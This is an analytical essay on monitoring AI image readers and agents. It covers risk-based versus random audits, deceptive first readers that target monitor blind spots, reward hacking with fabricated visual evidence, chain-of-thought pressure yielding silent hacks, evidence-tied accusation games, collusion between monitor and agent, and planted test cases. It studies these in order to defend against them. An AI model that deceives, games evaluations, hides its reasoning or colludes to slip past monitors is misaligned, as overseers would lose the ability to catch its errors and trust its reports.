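Abrich saw an extreme form of this accumulation in 120 recorded desktop runs. A model that checked every step stopped all 57 failed runs and all 63 sound ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. A small model that checked only the steps where data changed, with a correction for each program's normal appearance, stopped 26% of failed runs and 17.5% of sound ones. Without the correction, it stopped a larger share of sound runs (38%) than of failed ones (35%).

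Abrich argues that checking only the irreversible actions misses no errors in stored data, because every change has to pass through one of them. Every change does, but the mistake behind it may have occurred much earlier. Suppose an agent misreads a child's height on a growth chart as 101.5 cm and enters it in a medical record. A check that compares the saved value with the value the agent meant to save will pass, so the monitor has to reread the chart to catch the error.

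Other faults, such as a wrong figure in the agent's answer, involve no irreversible action. An agent that forgets to send a message never reaches the step that would trigger a check. An agent can also disclose private information by typing it into a search box, which a monitor may treat as ordinary navigation. When a check at the end catches an early mistake, the agent has already wasted the steps in between.

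Checking the final result against the user's request would cover the wrong answer and the forgotten message. Adding a check for each of the two irreversible actions makes three checks. If each has a 5% false alarm rate, together they would stop about 14% of sound runs. The monitor could also log the other steps without stopping the run, so that a reviewer can trace an error to its source.

### Checking everything, by risk or at random

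The choice between these methods depends on how many reviews an organisation can carry out. Suppose again that 50 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and that people can review 1,000 of them. Assume that a risk score places 85% of the faults in the riskiest tenth, which is close to the share of detected cancers that had a score of 10 in the interim MASAI data.

| Outputs reviewed | Reviews | Faulty outputs that reach a reviewer | Faults most likely to stay unseen |
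|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 50 | Those that the reviewer also misreads, or that the available evidence does not show |
| The riskiest tenth | 1,000 | About 42 | Plausible, confident errors with a low score |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | About 5 | Most individual faults, of every kind |

Reviewing by risk finds over eight times as many faults as random review for the same effort, but it misses some kinds of fault more than others. If a monitor's score depends on how uncertain the first reader sounds, a fluent invented description will rarely reach a reviewer. Retraining the score on the faults that reviewers found can make this worse, because the training data will contain few faults that score low.

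A random audit is poor at catching individual faults but can show what the risk score misses. Suppose reviewers also examine a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 outputs below the risk threshold. Each fault they find represents about 18 among the 9,000, so even a few would show that the score misses many.

Finding no faults in 500 outputs is only modest reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 54 faults among the 9,000. An audit of this size is better at revealing a sudden failure. If a new chart format made 5% of the low-risk outputs faulty, the sample would contain about 25 of them.

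The audit's reviewers should not know which outputs came from the low-risk group. MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk score in the hope that they would recall fewer low-risk women. Reviewers who expect to find nothing might likewise overlook faults. Mixing the audited outputs, unmarked, with the high-risk ones would avoid this.

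## When the first reader is deceptive

A deceptive AI system may deliberately make errors that its monitor is likely to miss, and it may also supply the evidence the monitor relies on. Two radiologists may overlook the same faint cancer, but neither chooses what to miss or gains from the other's failure. The miss rates from the screening programmes all describe unintentional errors of this kind. Both radiologists also receive the image directly from the mammography machine.

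### Average and worst-case misses

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of invented findings and 40% of omissions. If the first reader's honest errors split evenly between the two types, the monitor misses 22.5% of them. A deceptive first reader that only omits findings gets 40% of its omissions past the same monitor.

With m_i for the monitor's miss rate on faults of type i, and p_i for the share of honest errors that belong to that type,

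honest miss rate = Σ p_i m_i,

worst-case miss rate = the largest m_i.

The two measures can rank monitors differently.

| Monitor | Invented findings missed | Omissions missed | Honest errors missed, split evenly | Deceptive faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Better at invented findings | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Better at omissions | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 30% |
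| Equally good at both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last of the four monitors performs worst against honest errors and best against a deceptive first reader. A developer who compares monitors by average accuracy would reject it.

The worst case assumes that the first reader knows where the monitor is weak. If it picks the type the monitor is weaker on only 80% of the time, 33% of its faults get through, and if it guesses blindly, 22.5% do. Keeping the monitor's weaknesses from the first reader therefore reduces the share of faults that get through by up to 17.5 percentage points in this example.

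The miss rate for a broad category of faults can hide a much higher rate for some faults within it. A 40% miss rate on omissions could mean that the monitor misses 10% of two thirds of them and all of the remaining third. A deceiver that knew this could make only omissions of the last kind and never be caught. Testers need to divide fault types finely enough to find such gaps, but no test can rule out a gap that nobody thought to look for.

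A deceptive model can also misreport selectively. If it misreports one scan in 10,000, and only when the consequences are serious, its overall error rate hardly changes.

### Telling deception from error

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects instead of by intent. A system's output is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that differs from the system's own, that person acts reasonably on the belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. The survey treats hallucination separately, as a failure of ability from which the system does not systematically benefit.

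By this definition, a deceptive statement need not be false. If a model misreads 101.0 cm on a growth chart as 101.5 cm but reports 101.0 cm because that answer will please the user, the report is correct but deceptive. A second reader who compares it with the chart will find no error. Comparing a report with the image tests whether it is true, which is usually what the person relying on it needs to know, but a true report is weak evidence that the model is honest.

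*AI Deception* gives three signs that a false statement is part of a strategy: it becomes more likely as the benefit to the system grows, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled tests show that it changes what the recipient does. A tester could look for the first sign by showing a model the same charts many times and varying which answer would earn a reward. Honest misreadings should fall on both sides of the true value in much the same way whichever answer is rewarded, while strategic ones should lean towards the rewarded answer. The test would need a control with the same wording but no reward, because ordinary text beside an image can also change what a model reports seeing.

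The survey concludes that deception carries over from language models to multimodal models and multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy includes misleading outputs, such as deliberate underperformance on tests; written reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer; collusion; and the gaming of evaluations. All of these could occur when a model reads images, but the survey's general conclusion does not cover how often they do.

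### Fabricated evidence in image tasks

A model may learn to fabricate visual evidence simply because its training rewards doing so. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

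In one example, the model gave the right answer to a question about a chart but invented the visual evidence for it. This output would pass a check of the final answer, so a monitor has to check the cited evidence, even when the answer is correct, to determine whether the model read the chart.

Most of the experiments used images with requests that the model should either answer or refuse. The first reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. The second also scored keywords from a reference answer. The third added penalties for hallucination and a check for words describing visual evidence. A much larger Qwen model, which took no part in this training, then judged which responses were reward hacking. The table shows the percentage it identified on clear-cut cases.

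| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With answer keywords | With visual-evidence keywords as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer reduced hacking at every size, but adding the keyword check for visual evidence increased it again. A model can pass this check by naming objects, whether or not it has used the image. On ambiguous cases, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 36.7% under the third reward.

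For charts, Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether the evidence was in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than they suggest because the task changed along with the type of check. The same model judged the evidence during chart training and decided what counted as hacking, which may have biased the result in favour of that check. The whole study relies on that model's judgement instead of human labels, and on one family of models.

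Yao and colleagues also asked whether training had created the hacks or merely failed to remove old ones. They looked only at cases where the reward had risen compared with the model before reinforcement learning, and calculated

P(hack | reward after training > reward before training).

If the hacking rate is higher among the cases that training seemed to improve than it is overall, hacks are concentrated in those cases. This pattern appeared in several settings, with both small and large models. An overseer can make the same comparison using a monitor's scores. When a new version of the first reader scores higher, the outputs to examine by hand are the ones whose scores went up.

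Many of these hacks were needless refusals, which don't mislead anyone about an image. The fabricated evidence is closer to deception as the survey defines it, because the false statement earns the model a reward and training reinforces it. Both can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can also use a monitor's verdicts on a model's written reasoning to train that model. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can expose reward hacking in coding tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. Adding such a monitor's verdicts to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents as long as the training pressure was light.

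In a small training run at Google that applied more direct pressure, the share of a model's reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A hack was silent if the model's written reasoning did not mention it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

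Over the same run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number that it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

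In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, and the account does not discuss images.

The parallel for image tasks is an inference. If training penalises a model whenever its description of a scan looks unsupported, the model may learn either to read scans better or to write descriptions that look supported. The keyword results of Yao and colleagues suggest that the latter is more likely when the check is superficial.

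### Accusations tied to evidence

If the monitor stays fixed during training, the first model can learn to evade it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the monitor alongside the agent so that the monitor could adapt to new forms of deception. The monitor reads the full record of a run and either makes a specific accusation or reports that it found no deception. A third, fixed model then rules on the accusation. Li and colleagues call this model a verifier, but "referee" distinguishes it from verifiers that decide whether an agent finished its task.

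Every accusation has three parts: the behaviour, the evidence quoted from the record, and an explanation of how one proves the other. Software first confirms that the quoted material really appears in the record. The referee then decides whether the evidence supports the explanation. Writing R for the reward based on what the evaluator normally sees and V for the referee's score,

monitor's payoff = V,

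agent's payoff = R − λV,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice the agent's penalty never drops below zero, so it gains nothing from a false accusation.

In the theory, the monitor scores +c for exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. If the referee is always right and the expected penalty exceeds whatever the agent can gain by deceiving, honesty is the only stable outcome.

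The result still holds if the referee makes some mistakes. Suppose its average score for any given accusation is off by at most ε. On an honest run, a correct report of "no deception" then scores at least −ε, and a false accusation scores at most −c + ε, so the monitor still does better by telling the truth if ε < c/2. The penalty must also remain large enough to outweigh the gain from deceiving.

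Li and colleagues tested small language models on three text-based tasks. In one, the agent plays a professional who is hiding a bad motive or a mistake, and a user asks about it. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses.

| Agent | Trained on the task alone | With a fixed monitor making accusations | With a monitor trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.4 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
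| Qwen3-4B | 76.7 | 22.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9 | 96.6 | 7.2 |

The second and third columns use the same form of accusation, so the difference comes from training the monitor. With another fixed monitor, which gave only a verdict, deception fell and then rose sharply during training. Li and colleagues explain that once one deceptive answer gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates the agent's behaviour.

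The remaining 6% to 9% is uncertain. A GPT-5.6 model classified responses as deceptive or not, and its labels differed from those of human annotators on 6.7% of 480 samples, which is close to the deception rates in the last column. The published margins for those three rates are also large, at 17 to 19 points.

The other two tasks are easier to score, because the record shows whether the agent used a forbidden tool. Agents trained alongside a monitor almost never used one. In the shopping task, Qwen3-8B completed 85.9% of its purchases without the tools when the monitor was trained with it and 80.5% when the monitor was fixed, so training the monitor added little for this model. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.2% and 0%.

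The mechanical check on quotations was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it, the referee approved about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. They report that the complete system meets the ε < c/2 condition in practice, with ratios of ε to c between 0.18 and 0.49. But these ratios equal twice the larger of two average error rates, whereas the theorem concerns the referee's worst error on any case. A referee could meet the condition on average and still fail consistently on one kind of deception, as the monitor in the earlier example fails on omissions.

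Applying this method to images would also require checking the image itself. In an accusation about the growth chart, the second reader might quote the reported height of 101.5 cm, point to where the curve crosses age four, and say that the curve is at 101.0 cm there. Software can confirm that the report contains the quoted number, but a person or model has to read the curve. If the record contains only the first reader's description of the chart, the quotation check can confirm that the description exists but not that it is accurate. The referee therefore needs the original image and enough skill to read it.

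### An image channel outside the first model's control

The safeguards below are inferences from these studies and the earlier evidence on honest errors. They have not been tested together against a deceptive reader of images.

In the earlier example, where the first reader wrote the captions, an honest model repeated 80 of its 100 misreadings, and a deceptive model would repeat all 100. The same objection applies to crops the first reader selects and copies it forwards.

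A hospital can avoid this by having its image archive send each scan to both readers. For a computer-using agent, the software that runs the machine can take the screenshots and store them where the agent cannot change them. The agent still decides which pages to open, so the monitor also needs to observe the final state itself.

A close match between text and image proves little if the first model could have altered or chosen the image. *The Coherence Trap* (2026), a paper on disinformation, warns that multimodal models can write coherent, plausible false stories to fit manipulated pictures. It argues that earlier detection research underestimated the problem by concentrating on simpler, rule-based changes to the text. A monitor that looks for disagreement between a picture and its description would find none in such a case.

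An independent channel guarantees only that the monitor receives the right image. The acceptance test described earlier checks whether the monitor reads the relevant detail, and it should report a miss rate for each type of fault so that the worst rate is visible.

### Blinding in both directions

A deceptive first reader may write its report to persuade, so the monitor has more reason to read the image before the report than it would if the first reader were honest.

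Deception adds a reason to blind the first reader as well. If the first reader can see the monitor's instructions, flagging threshold or past verdicts, it can learn which faults get through. Training it on the monitor's verdicts has the same effect, even if it never reads them, because training rewards whatever passed.

If developers withheld every verdict from the first model, an honest agent would miss chances to repair mistakes, such as a record it failed to save, and developers would lose a training signal. They can instead use two monitors: a training monitor, which gives the model feedback and contributes to its training, and a held-out monitor, whose verdicts never reach the model in any form. If the training monitor's flags become rarer but the held-out monitor's do not, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor's flags instead of improving. If developers repeatedly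 choose the version of the model that the held-out monitor rates highest, that monitor will gradually become unreliable too.

### Audits the first model cannot predict

A risk score helps reviewers find honest faults efficiently, but a deceptive model can aim for a low score. In the earlier comparison, reviewing the riskiest tenth of outputs caught about 42 of 50 honest faults, while reviewing a random tenth caught about 5. If a deceptive model keeps all 50 of its faults below the risk threshold, the risk-based review catches none of them, while the random review still catches about 5.

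Random audits work best against repeated deception. If reviewers audit each output with probability a and recognise a fault with probability d, their chance of catching at least one of n faults is

1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ.

If reviewers audit 5% of outputs and recognise a fault 90% of the time, they have a 4.5% chance of catching any single fault but a 90% chance of catching at least one of 50. This assumes that they recognise each fault independently of the others. If the first reader exploits the same blind spot all 50 times, more audits of the same kind will not help, so some audits should use a different method or a different reader.

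Such an audit will usually miss a single fault with serious consequences, so high-stakes outputs, such as a scan report before surgery, need a full second reading every time. The organisation should also draw the audit sample only after the first model's output is final, using a method the model cannot observe.

Audits might deter deception as well as detect it. If deceiving earns a model a gain G and being caught costs it the gain and a penalty P, deception does not pay when

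adP > (1 − ad)G.

If the chance of being caught is 4.5%, the penalty has to be about 21 times the gain to deter deception. Li and colleagues' condition on the size of the penalty follows the same logic. Their condition applies during training, when developers can set the penalty, but developers cannot assume that a finished model will respond to the threat of a penalty.

### Planted cases with known answers

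Planted cases are cases whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers can measure how often the first reader is wrong by placing charts with confirmed values among its ordinary work. They can also send the monitor reports that contain deliberate errors to see which ones it fails to catch.

Organisers can estimate the worst-case miss rate by planting errors, because they choose how many of each type to include. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of one type, they need 59 cases of that type with no misses. Ten types would take 590 cases, many more than they would need for an average over all types.

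These tests fail if a model can tell planted cases from real ones. *AI Deception* lists gaming evaluations and deliberately underperforming among known forms of deception, so good behaviour on recognisable tests is poor evidence. Organisers should draw planted cases from the same sources as real ones, give them the same format and replace them regularly. Planted cases will still cover only the faults that someone imagined, so random audits of real outputs remain necessary.

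### A monitor from a different model family

Choosing a monitor from another family did not reliably reduce joint misses when the errors were honest. Deception adds one reason to choose a different family, because a model may be better at predicting the weaknesses of a model from its own family. But family matters less than whether the monitors have different weaknesses.

Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of invented findings and 40% of omissions, and their errors are independent within each type. Together they miss 0.25% of invented findings and 16% of omissions. If the second monitor instead misses 40% of invented findings and 5% of omissions, the pair misses 2% of each type. Each monitor's average miss rate across the two types is unchanged, but a deceiver's best chance of going undetected falls from 16% to 2%. Testing monitors on planted cases can reveal which pairs complement each other,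 which can't be inferred from who developed them.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the agent and monitor usually started from the same model, and the method still reduced deception. A shared origin therefore does not prevent the method from working when training sets the two against each other and a referee checks the accusations. The experiments do not show whether a monitor from a different model family would have done better.

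### Monitors that deceive or collude

A monitor is itself a model, so it may be deceptive or may cooperate with the first reader. *AI Deception* describes how collusion can emerge between AI agents when hiding information is advantageous. Two models can collude without exchanging messages or making an agreement. If both have learned to value the same outcome, each may overlook the other's faults, and an overseer would see only a monitor that rarely objects.

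One reply is to reward the monitor for exposing deception, as Li and colleagues do, so that it loses reward by staying silent about a fault it could prove. But their scoring rule can penalise silence only if the referee recognises a deception that nobody has alleged, which is the task the monitor was meant to perform. Requiring accusations to be tied to evidence protects well against false alarms but much less well against a monitor that chooses to say nothing.

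Planted errors fill part of this gap, because the organisers know that a monitor should object to each one. To avoid detection, a colluding monitor would have to object to the planted errors and pass the real ones, which it can do only if it can tell them apart. Realistic planted errors therefore protect against collusion as well as ordinary misses.

Another approach is to use a weaker monitor, on the view that a less capable model is less able to scheme subtly. Li and colleagues paired a Qwen3-8B agent with a three-billion-parameter monitor, and deception in the role-play task was 5.6%, compared with 7.2% with the larger monitor. *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a more capable reasoning model. In both cases, the evidence was text that the weaker model could read. On a difficult scan, a weaker monitor may be honest and still miss the fault.

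Debate is a third approach. It gives one model a reason to expose another. The debaters that Adhikari and Lapata tested each defended the answer they had reached on their own, so the results do not show what happens when a debater sets out to win with a false description, or when two debaters agree not to contradict each other. Adhikari and Lapata also use the arguments from debates as training data, so a false description that wins could teach other models the same false reading.

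Developers can also make it harder for the two models to cooperate by limiting what passes between them. The monitor can start each case with no memory of earlier ones, receive the image from the archive, and give its first answer before it sees any text from the first reader. The two models could still independently choose not to report the same finding, so people should read some of the original images themselves, including some from cases where the first reader and the monitor agreed.
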